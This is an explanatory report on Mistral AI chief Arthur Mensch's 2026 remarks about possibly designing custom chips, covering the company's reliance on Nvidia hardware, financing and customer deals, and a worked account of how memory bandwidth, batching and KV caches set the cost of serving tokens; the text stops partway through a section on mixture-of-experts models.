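# Arthur Mensch on custom AI chips and Mistral's dependence on Nvidia (May 2026)

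## What Mensch said about chips, and the background to it

Arthur Mensch is the co-founder and chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops AI models and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. In an interview that CNBC reported on 28 May 2026, he said that Mistral does not design its own chips but has not ruled it out, and that owning chips "should come at some point". His reason was that chips built specially for AI can make models cheaper to run. He said that for now Mistral relies on Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use.

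Designing an advanced chip is a large one-time expense, and the companies best known for doing it, such as Google and Amazon, are many times Mistral's size. Whether Mistral should follow them depends on costs and quantities. Mensch committed himself to less than some headlines suggested.

The full conversation, with CNBC's Arjun Kharpal, came out on 2 June as an episode of the podcast *The Tech Download*. *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026) is its transcript. It garbles some names (Koyeb, a cloud start-up that Mistral bought in February, appears as "COAB"), so individual words may be wrong, but the passage on chips makes sense as it stands.

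### Mistral, Nvidia and the terms of the interview

Mistral is three years old and small compared with its American rivals. VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that the company employed 1,000 people and was aiming for €1 billion of revenue in 2026. Its 2025 revenue was €200 million, according to DigitalToday (2026). Its last funding round before the interview, in September 2025, valued it at €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips, led the round and was Mistral's largest shareholder at the time of the interview.

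Mensch told Kharpal that Mistral's business is "transforming electrons into tokens". A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and produces. AI developers charge by the token, so the cost of producing each one matters to Mistral.

Producing tokens takes two stages of computation. First, before releasing a model, the developer trains it, which sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The second stage is inference, also called serving, which means running the trained model to answer customers' requests. Each request costs money to answer.

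Both stages run mostly on GPUs, programmable processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. Nvidia sells most of them, partly because developers first wrote most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving those programs to another maker's chip takes work. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in stacks of memory chips, and its speed often limits how fast the processor can produce tokens. Nvidia designs its GPUs but leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan.

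Kharpal asked about ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which are custom chips that do a narrow set of computations. A GPU can run almost any parallel program, while a custom AI chip gives up some of that flexibility to do the arithmetic of AI models more cheaply. Engineers call both accelerators.

### The data centres behind the question

Kharpal turned to chips at the end of a long exchange about data centres, one of which Mistral had just announced. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), the company's summary of its first conference, describes a new 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis, south of Paris, which would be used only for inference and was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. Operators measure a data centre by its electrical capacity because that limits how many chips it can run.

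Mistral already had a larger site nearby, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, where it had been training its models since early 2026. VentureBeat puts the site's capacity at 40 megawatts, while Nvidia puts it at 44. A third site, at Borlänge in Sweden, was planned for 2027 with Nvidia's next generation of GPUs.

Mistral's targets go well beyond this. In his first question, Kharpal said he thought the company planned to invest €4 billion in data centres in France and Sweden, and to reach 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) by 2030. Mensch did not correct him, and VentureBeat reports the same figures. The two French sites together come to about a quarter of the 2027 target and a twentieth of the 2030 one. VentureBeat does not break down the €4 billion, and it is unclear how much of the gigawatt that sum would pay for. Kharpal compared the €4 billion with the $700 billion or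 more that he said the big American cloud companies would spend on AI infrastructure this year. Mistral's multi-year commitment is less than 1% of that.

Kharpal asked Mensch why Mistral was building computing capacity when others rent it. Mensch replied that some customers, especially in defence and manufacturing, treat their supply of tokens as a critical supply-chain problem and want a European provider that controls the service from end to end. At the conference he said that to bring AI into large companies, a provider has to "own the full stack", meaning every layer from the data centre to the finished application. His chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, gave a more practical reason: computing capacity had become scarce, and building it was a way to secure some. Demand was also rising. Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist, told the conference audience that AI agents, programs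 in which a model works through a long task and operates other software, are "extremely token-hungry".

Chips are the obvious gap in Mistral's stack. The company develops the models and serving software and runs data centres of its own, but it buys the processors from Nvidia, an American supplier.

Mensch did not treat the gap as urgent, though. Kharpal pointed out that American companies design the leading AI chips, that Taiwan makes them, and that much of the memory comes from South Korea. "It's not that much of a problem", Mensch said. He described the semiconductor supply chain as fairly balanced, because it depends on ASML in the Netherlands as well as on TSMC, the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and Nvidia. He was worried about digital services, for which he said Europe pays the United States $250 billion a year. He said Mistral would focus on those services, where it had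 an edge. He added that if enough data centres were built in Europe, a company like Samsung or TSMC might one day find it worthwhile to open a chip factory there.

Mensch turned to custom chips about two and a half minutes after this exchange, and he argued from cost. He had just set aside European independence as a reason to want a European chip, even though he talks about independence more than almost any other executive in the industry.

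Mensch was also asked whether the American cloud companies were overspending. He said that customers who spend a euro on tokens must get about two euros back, or "the entire thing is going to collapse". Cheaper tokens make that return easier to reach.

### The answer on custom chips

After Mensch mentioned in passing that new chip designers were trying to disrupt the market, Kharpal asked how much work Mistral was doing on "designing your own ASICs", and named Google, Amazon and Microsoft as precedents. Mensch answered for a little over a minute. He moved back and forth between a chip that Mistral might design one day and chips that other companies are designing now, so his remarks about the two are easy to confuse. The table lists his remarks in the order he made them.

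| What Mensch said | Whose chip he was talking about |
|---|---|
| "we don't do it yet"; "we're not ruling it out" | A Mistral design |
| It is possible to "lower the cost of deploying tokens to a meaningful extent" | Any custom chip |
| "we're working with a few chip designers" who build custom ASICs | Other companies' chips |
| "They take our models and they try to make it work" | Other companies' chips |
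| Mistral's software can "create tokens with a multitude of chips" | Other companies' chips |
| "Today we're really focused on making the models and operating the chips" | Chips that Mistral buys |
| "Owning the chips may come I think it should come at some point" | Most likely a Mistral design |
| "for now we are relying on Nvidia which is a great partner" | Nvidia's GPUs |
| "we're testing a few things here and there" | Unclear, probably other companies' chips |

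"Owning the chips" is a vague phrase, because Mistral already owns the Nvidia GPUs it buys and installs in its own data centres. Mensch must have meant more than that, and since Kharpal had asked about design, the natural reading is a chip of Mistral's own design. Mistral could also get there by buying a chip start-up, as it bought Koyeb for part of its serving expertise, or by paying an outside firm to do most of the engineering. Mensch moved from "may" to "should" within the sentence, presenting ownership first as a possibility and then as something he thinks desirable, which is still some way from a plan.

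The only work in progress on custom chips that Mensch described, in the middle of his answer, is being done by other companies, which he did not name. They adapt Mistral's models to their hardware, and Mistral contributes software that can run the models on different kinds of chip. He said that these chip designers "do much better job than we do". He may have meant that they are better at designing chips or at fitting the models to them, and either would be a reason to leave the work to them.

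When Kharpal summed up, he again confused chips designed by Mistral with chips from outside designers. He described "self-designed chips" as being in a "research phase", with Mistral "seeing how they work with your models". That description fits the outside designers' chips much better, because Mistral could not try out its own chip before designing it, and Mensch had begun by saying that Mistral does not design chips yet.

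There is also a gap in the reasoning, because the saving Mensch described is a reason for Mistral to design its own chip only if it can't buy one nearly as good. If one of the designers he is working with brought out a chip that served Mistral's models at two-thirds of the cost of a GPU, Mistral could get that saving as a customer, without paying for a design team. Its own chip would have to beat the one on sale by enough to repay the cost of designing it. Mensch may well have an answer, perhaps control over the product or avoiding the supplier's profit margin, but he did not give it here.

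### What the answer leaves open

Mensch gave no date beyond "at some point", which could mean next year or the 2030s. He also didn't mention a budget, a foundry or a design partner. A design partner is a company, such as Broadcom, that turns a customer's chip architecture into a product a foundry can manufacture, and a newcomer would normally need one. These omissions would be expected if Mensch were interested in custom chips but Mistral had no programme to develop them. They don't prove that, since companies often keep early chip work quiet.

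He also did not say whether the chip would be for training or inference. His reason suggests inference, because he wants to cut the cost of serving tokens, and a site like Les Ulis, which does only that, would be the natural place to install the chip. But when Mistral announced that site, it said that training and inference hardware were converging. If that is right, it favours GPUs, which can switch between the two jobs as demand changes, over an inference-only chip.

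Mistral could use a custom chip more easily for some customers than for others. Mensch told Kharpal that business customers "don't want to see the infrastructure". They send requests to a service and pay for the results, so Mistral could change the chips and they might never notice. AI laboratories rent GPUs directly from Mistral and generally want to run their own software on them, much of it written with CUDA in mind. Other customers, including the bank BNP Paribas, run Mistral's models on their own premises. A Mistral chip would be of little use for these last two groups unless they chose to adopt it. A custom chip could therefore take over only part of Mistral's headline capacity in megawatts, and Mensch gave no figures from which to work out how much.

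### From "not ruling it out" to "plans"

News reports made Mensch's answer sound firmer than it was. According to DigitalToday, CNBC reported that Mistral is "considering designing its own chips", which is a fair but slightly generous description of a company that isn't ruling it out. DigitalToday's paraphrase of Mensch goes further, saying that the time *will* come when Mistral makes its own chips, whereas in the transcript Mensch said "may" and "should".

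The headline of NDTV's *This AI Startup, Backed By NVIDIA* goes further still, stating that the company "Plans To Design Its Own Computer Chips". The article itself says only that the company is "planning to explore the possibility", then quotes Mensch to the effect that the company is not ruling it out. Only this last and weakest version comes from Mensch. CNBC's description of the podcast episode only lists "custom chips" among the topics.

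In May 2026 Mistral was interested in custom chips and was testing unspecified "things". For anyone judging its strategy, that is very different from having a plan. A company with a plan would have begun hiring chip engineers and negotiating with a foundry, and its spending would already show it. NDTV also groups Mistral with OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which have either built chips or contracted to have them made.

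### Samsung and Nvidia, before and after the interview

On 2 April, before his interview with Kharpal, Mensch visited a Samsung campus in Hwaseong, South Korea, and met Jeon Young-hyun, the head of the company's chip division. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* (2026) cites industry sources who said that the two explored working together on AI chip supply chains. Samsung makes high-bandwidth memory and also runs a foundry, so it could in principle supply much of a Mistral chip. But the visit may simply have been about securing memory for data centres, since Mensch told Kharpal that the world was short of both chips and memory.

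The relationship grew closer in September, when Samsung led a €3 billion investment in Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, names the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leader, and Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* confirms the valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double the figure of a year earlier. The cooperation Samsung has described is about using Mistral's models to detect defects and tune equipment in Samsung's own chip production, not about helping Mistral with chips. According to the profile page *Arthur Mensch*, he told CNBC at the time that the money would go on training capacity, infrastructure for business customers, industrial AI and expansion abroad; the page's summary of his remarks does not mention chip design.

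The new capital and firmer orders make a custom chip easier to afford. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reported that five large European organisations, including ASML, agreed in August to buy multi-year units of computing capacity. Such commitments help a company that wants to design its own chips, because it needs to know years ahead how many it will use. But they also give Mistral a deadline for delivering the capacity, and chips it can order today are the safer way to meet it.

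In an undated remark on the same profile page, Mensch explains why Mistral began to own GPUs. He said computing power was going to be scarce, and he wanted few intermediaries between the user and the owners of the critical supply, by which he meant chip providers, "Nvidia in particular". This is an argument for moving closer to Nvidia in the supply chain. On 21 October, five months after Mensch said that Mistral was relying on Nvidia "for now", Mistral announced a further collaboration with Nvidia on software for engineers. It combines the model Mistral Large 4 with Nvidia's computing hardware and CUDA-X, a set of software libraries built on CUDA.

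## How far Mistral depends on Nvidia

Nvidia makes every GPU listed on *The frontier AI cloud*, the page where Mistral sells computing capacity. Nvidia also owns shares in Mistral, works with it on models and software, and appears to use some of Mistral's computing capacity. Mistral's own chip would replace Nvidia's processors, but the company has also taken on loans, written software and signed customer contracts with those processors in mind, which affects how easily it could switch.

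### The GPUs and the sites

The Next Web (2026) reports that until 2026 Mistral ran its models on machines rented from cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Google and Microsoft, and that its customers got their GPUs from the same companies. Mistral still relied on Nvidia's chips, and trained Large 3, its main model of December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs.

Mistral began buying its own equipment in April 2025. The first racks of GB200s arrived that July and the first GB300s in December. Both combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace central processor, and the GB300 has the newer version of the GPU, Blackwell Ultra. The GB200s were in production use by February 2026, and the first outside customers arrived in March.

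The largest purchase Mistral has announced is 13,800 GB300 GPUs for Bruyères-le-Châtel, a site built by the French company Eclairion. The GPUs were to bring the site to 44 megawatts, according to Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*. Nvidia's figures are higher. In June 2025 it said the first phase would have 18,000 GPUs, some Blackwell and some Blackwell Ultra, and a year later it wrote that 18,000 "GB200 systems" were already operating. Most likely, 18,000 is the total of the 13,800 GB300s and about 4,200 older GB200s, and the later post loosely calls them all GB200s. Mistral has not published a breakdown.

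The site is working, whatever the exact count. In October 2026 Mistral released a preview of Large 4, a model with about one trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained it from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Mistral puts the number at 3,800. Either figure is a little over a fifth of 18,000.

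The Swedish site, planned for 2027, is at an earlier stage. Mistral is leasing capacity there from EcoDataCenter, a Swedish data-centre operator, as part of a €1.2 billion investment, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the underlying infrastructure. The site will host Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, according to StorageNewsletter's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter Partner to Build AI-focused Data Center in Sweden* (2026). The Swedish site was still under construction in September, when Mealha, in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*, described one Mistral facility, outside Paris, as running.

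Mistral may still have room for processors from a company other than Nvidia at Les Ulis, the 10-megawatt inference site, because VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026) names Nvidia's Vera Rubin for Sweden but no chip for Les Ulis.

Mistral could leave Nvidia as a supplier by ordering other hardware for sites it has not yet filled, without removing anything already installed. It would have to order early enough for the builders to plan the power and cooling around that hardware. Bruyères-le-Châtel is full or nearly full, and Sweden is planned around Nvidia, but Mistral still has time to choose a supplier for most of the capacity it wants to add by 2030.

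Events since the interview have made this dependence look riskier than Mensch suggested in May, when he said that Europe's reliance on foreign chips was "not that much of a problem". In June the US government restricted foreign access to two advanced models from Anthropic, the American AI developer. Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, pointed out that the Nvidia chips in Mistral's data centres are American-designed too. A similar restriction on chips would leave Mistral's installed GPUs running but could stop it from adding more. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters in September that there is "politics involved in the access of these solutions" and that it is important not to compromise the supply chain. He was explaining why Europe needs its own AI provider, but the same argument applies to the provider's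 chips.

### The loan and the shareholder

Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to help pay for the 13,800 GPUs. Seven banks lent the money, including BNP Paribas, HSBC and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. According to Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, the loan has two parts, of about $720 million and €94 million. The total comes to about $60,000 per GPU, but this is not the price of a chip, because the loan also covers installation, operation and maintenance, and Mistral may have added money of its own.

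Linklaters, which advised the banks, calls the deal the first limited recourse financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe. The banks agreed to rely mainly on the GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel and the income they earn for repayment. If that income fell short, Mistral could lose the GPUs, but the banks could pursue its other assets only within agreed limits. With an ordinary loan, banks can generally pursue all of a company's assets if it defaults.

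The exact collateral for the loan is not public. Laurent noted that Mistral did not disclose the terms when it announced the deal, and Linklaters does not list what the banks could seize. Lenders in this kind of deal normally take rights over the equipment and the contracts that bring in revenue, and these banks probably did too.

Revenue matters to the lenders as much as hardware does. Lambda, an American company that rents out GPUs, borrowed $926 million for servers dedicated to a single customer with an investment-grade credit rating, according to Davis Polk's *Lambda $926 million senior secured term loan B facility*. Investors could judge that loan largely by whether the customer would pay. Mistral's site has more varied sources of income, since Linklaters says it will be used to train Mistral's and customers' models and to serve inference. Gide adds that the capacity "will notably be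 made available to Nvidia". On that wording, Nvidia is one of the site's users. If Nvidia pays for the capacity, some of the money that repays the loan comes from the company that sold the chips. Linklaters does not mention this arrangement, and its size is unclear.

Mistral could probably buy other chips while this loan is outstanding, as long as the GPUs it already has keep earning enough to repay it. Borrowing against a chip of its own would be much harder. If Mistral defaulted today, the banks could sell or rent its GPUs to the many companies that already use Nvidia's hardware. Few others could use a chip designed around Mistral's models and software, so a bank would get little for it. Lenders are taking more risk than they used to. The law firm Clifford Chance's guide to such deals, *GPU infrastructure* (2026), says that lenders in Western Europe now finance sites whose capacity has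 no customer yet. But a site's land and power connection keep their value whichever chips are installed there. Mistral would probably have to pay for its first custom chips with shareholders' money, or with a loan guaranteed by the whole company.

Mistral raised €3 billion from shareholders in September, in the round that Samsung led. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* lists Nvidia among the existing investors that took part. The reports of the round do not give the size of Nvidia's investment or mention any condition that Mistral must buy Nvidia's chips. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Bergqvist said the money would power Mistral's models and pay for research.

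A supplier that invests in a customer gets some of the money back as orders. Nvidia's stake also gives it a reason to want Mistral to succeed, which may help Mistral when GPUs are scarce. The two companies are also working with Bpifrance and the investment company MGX to expand Campus AI, a French network of data centres. Its main site is planned at 1.4 gigawatts, more than Mistral's entire target for 2030. These arrangements don't forbid Mistral from designing a chip, and Nvidia could remain a shareholder if it did. But Mistral might lose Nvidia's goodwill, which it would still need because it would keep buying GPUs for years while developing its own chip.

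### Models and software

Nvidia supplies Mistral with hardware, and its engineers have also worked on Mistral's models. The two companies developed the model Mistral NeMo together, and in December 2025 Nvidia described how it had optimised the Mistral 3 family for its own systems. Large 3, the biggest of that family, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token. Serving such a model quickly requires spreading it over many GPUs, which must constantly exchange data.

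Several of Nvidia's technologies help with this. NVLink connects the GPUs in a rack so closely that they can work as if they shared one memory. NVFP4 is a number format that stores each parameter in about four bits, so the GPU has less data to move. Dynamo is software that can assign reading a request and writing the answer to different GPUs, because the two jobs strain the hardware in different ways. Nvidia reported that, with these techniques, Large 3 had ten times the performance on a GB200 rack that it had on the previous-generation H200. Nvidia did not say in the post how much each technique contributed, or whether the comparison is per GPU or per unit of electricity, so it is hard to work out the cost saving from the figure.

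None of these gains is permanently built into the model. Mistral publishes the parameters of many of its models, and another company's chip can run them if engineers write suitable software for it. Nvidia also optimised vLLM and SGLang, open-source programs that can serve models on other companies' chips as well as its own. But engineers would have to redo much of the tuning for a custom chip, which would compete with Nvidia's latest hardware running software that Nvidia's engineers had tuned for Mistral's models.

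Training is harder to move to other chips than serving. Training Large 4 occupied thousands of GPUs for about two months, and a fault in new hardware or software could waste much of a run that long. Mistral may also build future models on a general-purpose base model that it is developing with Nvidia through the Nemotron Coalition, a group of developers that Nvidia set up. If the coalition publishes that model openly, as it intends to, Mistral could keep using it without buying from Nvidia.

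Under the engineering collaboration of 21 October, Mistral will use more of Nvidia's software. Mistral sells models that predict physical behaviour, such as the airflow over a wing, and trains them on the results of conventional simulations. It will speed up its data generation and physics modelling with Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries and Warp, a tool for writing GPU simulations in Python. It will also connect its models to Omniverse, Nvidia's software for 3D scenes. The two companies will publish benchmarks and datasets for comparing physics models. They also plan tests for AI agents that use engineering software, including chip-design programs.

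A custom chip for serving language models would help little with any of this, because physics simulation needs different calculations, often with more precise numbers, and programs written with Warp are meant for Nvidia's GPUs. Mistral could move its chat and coding services to its own chip and still need Nvidia for the industrial business it is building with companies such as Airbus and BMW. To leave Nvidia entirely, it would have to adapt its language models and either rewrite its simulation tools or run them on rented GPUs.

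### What customers have bought

In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) said Mistral would expand its capacity with "thousands of the latest NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs", and Microsoft would use part of this capacity for AI development and its own cloud and AI services. Dastin reported that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres. Mensch declined to give him specifics, so the length of the agreement and the amount of capacity are unknown.

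The contract is not public and may allow Mistral to substitute other hardware, but the announcement suggests that this would be difficult. It names the GPU generation and quotes Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president in charge of large-scale computing, as saying that Mistral and Microsoft will deploy Vera Rubin systems "at scale". Microsoft's customers will also expect software written for Nvidia's GPUs to work on these systems. So the agreement probably ties the capacity Microsoft is paying for to Nvidia, although nothing in the announcement would stop Mistral from installing other chips elsewhere.

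The commitment is also large for Mistral, which was aiming for €1 billion of revenue in 2026. A customer that spends several times that amount, even over a number of years, has a lot of influence over what Mistral builds next. Microsoft designs its own AI chips, but in this deal it is paying for Nvidia's.

Customers for European Compute Units, which Mistral introduced in August, commit money for several years in return for access to computing capacity, much of which Mistral has yet to build. They sign up for around five years with no early exit, according to Stanciuc, who cites Lacroix, the chief technology officer. The first five customers are ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Since ASML is also a large shareholder, its order is weaker evidence of demand in the wider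 market than one from an unconnected company would be.

The announcement of these units, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), does not name a chip. Mistral promises access to "Mistral-built infrastructure", which customers can use across all of its cloud products as their needs change. The published terms commit the customer to Mistral for five years but leave the choice of hardware to Mistral, which could serve the customer's requests with GPUs one year and a custom chip the next. Individual contracts might be stricter, and a customer that rents GPUs directly would get Nvidia's, because Mistral's cloud page offers no others.

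Some of these customers come to Mistral for independence from foreign suppliers, which makes its use of American chips a little awkward. Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, says in the announcement that "innovating without relying on foreign actors is an imperative for Europe". He then speaks of keeping control over data and models, which Mistral can offer on American chips. Taken literally, though, his first statement would also require a European processor.

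According to the same announcement, most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Mistral does not choose the chips there, so that part of its business depends on Nvidia only as much as those customers do.

### "For now", six months later

Mistral's reliance on Nvidia has grown since the interview. Nvidia's GPUs already filled its data centres in May, so their share had little room to grow, but their number and the commitments between the companies have increased. Microsoft has agreed to pay for capacity built with the next generation of GPUs, Nvidia has invested again, and the October agreement brings more of Nvidia's software into Mistral's products. In the same announcement, Mistral said it was adding more Nvidia-powered infrastructure as it works towards its 1-gigawatt target. It has announced no comparable order for another company's chips.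 It may be testing some, as Mensch said in May, but small-scale tests would not much reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

The compute units are slight evidence that Mistral could become less dependent on Nvidia, because they provide long-term income without being tied to a particular chip. The September funding is also evidence of this, since Mistral could spend some of it on a chip design and Samsung, one of the lead investors, manufactures chips, but these are only possibilities so far.

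Mealha reports that at the time of the September round, Mensch described a different kind of independence as the long-term plan, "to fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves". He said the computing power Mistral owns would grow "around 100% in the next five years". Taken literally, that would raise the two French sites' 54 megawatts to 108, far short of a gigawatt. Doubling every year would give about 860 megawatts in 2030, so he probably meant 100% a year.

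If Mistral reached that goal, it could run its models without Microsoft, Google or CoreWeave, but it would depend on Nvidia as much as before and would buy far more from it. When Mistral launched its computing business in June 2025, it argued that the ownership of AI infrastructure "should not be restricted to two or three powerful companies". Owning the data centres addresses that concern about cloud providers, but one company, Nvidia, still supplies the GPUs inside them.

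Owning its hardware lets Mistral choose which processors to install, whereas as a cloud tenant it was limited to the chips its provider offered. Mistral would need that freedom to use a chip of its own design, but so far it has used it to get Nvidia's newest products early. Lacroix told the conference in May that owning the hardware lets Mistral be "at the very bleeding edge of what infrastructure provides", and gave the Vera Rubin GPUs going to Sweden as an example.

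## Where the cost of a token comes from and what a custom chip can cut

Mensch slightly qualified his claim that custom chips can lower the cost of tokens "to a meaningful extent". In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, he said of the possible savings that "it's not low hanging fruits, but there are fruit".

Recent tests support Mensch. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark of AI chips, found in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) that Google's custom chip delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than two recent Nvidia GPUs. But a custom chip can be cheaper just because its owner doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, and Nvidia can match many of the technical savings. Looking at what the chip does when it answers a request helps show which savings would last.

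### Why producing tokens is slow

A chip answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel and use each parameter it fetches from memory on many tokens. Arithmetic speed usually limits this stage.

In the second stage, decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from high-bandwidth memory again, since its on-chip memory is far too small to keep them. The arithmetic on each parameter takes much less time than fetching it, so memory speed usually limits decode.

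This imbalance has grown. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, say that both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's own chips are inefficient at decode.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses the standard roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a chip's speed. The maximum speed is the lower of two numbers: the chip's peak arithmetic speed, and its memory speed multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches. Amazon's Trainium3 chip, for example, can perform 2,520 trillion 8-bit operations a second and fetch 4.9 trillion bytes a second, so it would need to do about 514 operations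 per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decoding a single request with 8-bit parameters takes about two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of serving tokens follows from a simple formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip × 1,000,000 ÷ tokens per hour

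A chip's hourly cost includes its purchase price spread over its working life, plus electricity, the building, networking and maintenance. A custom chip can make tokens cheaper by lowering the hourly cost or by producing more tokens per hour.

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. One with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter. Suppose a chip can fetch 8 terabytes a second from memory, roughly the speed of a Blackwell GPU, and costs $3 an hour (an assumed price). It can then fetch the whole model 80 times a second. Serving one request at a time, it produces 80 tokens a second, or 288,000 an hour, so a million tokens cost $10.42.

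Operators avoid most of this cost by batching, which means decoding many requests together. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every request in the batch. With 64 requests, it still fetches the model 80 times a second, but each pass produces 64 tokens, for a total of 5,120 tokens a second at about $0.16 per million. Each customer still gets 80 tokens a second. At this batch size the chip does about 128 operations per byte fetched, so a chip with Trainium3's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed could take roughly four times as many requests before arithmetic became the limit.

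Real chips are slower than the example assumes. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one request at a time. Nvidia's H100 reached 27% of its peak memory speed, while the much slower L4 reached 81%. At 27%, the $10.42 in the example would become about $39. The loss is probably smaller for a large model, because each pass takes longer and fixed delays matter less. Even so, faster memory may not make tokens proportionally cheaper.

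Batching raises a system's total output but slows the response each user gets. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin that the industry group MLCommons published in November. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens a second in total, about 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, 61 times as many, but each user got 32. One request in ten waited more than 9 seconds for its first token, compared with 0.2 seconds at the lighter load.

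The cost per token therefore depends on how fast the answers have to be. SemiAnalysis measured the GB300, the GPU that Mistral bought for Bruyères-le-Châtel, running GLM 5.3, an open model with 744 billion parameters. A million tokens cost $0.037 when each user got 130 tokens a second and $0.115 at 224 tokens a second. These costs are far below those in the example, largely because the test replays long coding sessions and appears to count prompt tokens, most of which the chip has already processed and stored.

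### The stored attention state

The example so far leaves out the data the chip stores for each request. When a model produces a token, a step called attention relates it to all the earlier tokens in the conversation. To avoid repeating work, the chip keeps two sets of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and values, in a KV cache. Each request has its own cache, which the chip has to read for every new token. Batching doesn't spread these reads across requests, because no two requests share an entire cache.

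Patel and Singh give the size of the cache in bytes as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2. The first 2 accounts for the keys and the values, and the last is the number of bytes in each 16-bit number. A head is one of the parallel parts of the attention step. For Mistral 7B, an early Mistral model, the cache takes 0.5 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it would take 17.2 gigabytes, more than the 14.6 gigabytes of the model itself.

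If each of the 64 requests in the example has a cache of 1 gigabyte, each pass moves 164 gigabytes instead of 100. *BOOST* (2026) gives 1 gigabyte as the cache size for the much larger DeepSeek R1 at about 32,000 tokens, which is so small because DeepSeek's design compresses the cache. The table shows the effect of this extra data, and what happens if the chip costs half as much or has memory twice as fast.

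| Case | Data fetched per pass | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, cache ignored | 100 GB | 80 | $10.42 |
| 64 requests, cache ignored | 100 GB | 5,120 | $0.16 |
| 64 requests with cache | 164 GB | 3,122 | $0.27 |
| 64 requests with cache, at $1.50 an hour | 164 GB | 3,122 | $0.13 |
| 64 requests with cache, at 16 TB a second | 164 GB | 6,244 | $0.13 |

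The cache also limits how far larger batches can lower the cost. If every token requires reading a gigabyte of cache, a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second can't produce more than 8,000 tokens a second at any batch size, so the cost can't fall below about $0.10 per million tokens.

Halving the hourly cost and doubling the memory speed reduce the cost of a token equally, but they are not equally easy for a newcomer. Ma and Patterson list eight stacks of memory for Nvidia's Rubin GPU, each capable of about 2 terabytes a second, so Nvidia's new generation could reach about 16 terabytes a second. A custom chip with memory twice as fast as Blackwell's would only match Rubin.

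A chip also needs enough memory to serve many requests at once. In an example from *FlashAccel* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 of the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Each request of about 8,000 tokens needs 2 gigabytes of cache, so the GPU can serve only eight at a time and loses much of the benefit of batching.

AI agents make this worse because their sessions are long. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. Almost all of that input repeats earlier turns of the session, so the chip can skip most of the reading if it still has the cache. In one comparison, 91% of the input was already in fast memory on Nvidia's B300. On the B200, which has less memory, the figure was 73%, even though it served only about half as many sessions. For this kind of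 work, a custom chip with fast memory but too little of it could end up more expensive than a GPU.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token. Most of the model's parameters belong to groups called experts, and a small part of the model, the router, selects a few experts for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the chip fetches 41 gigabytes per token for a single request instead of 675.

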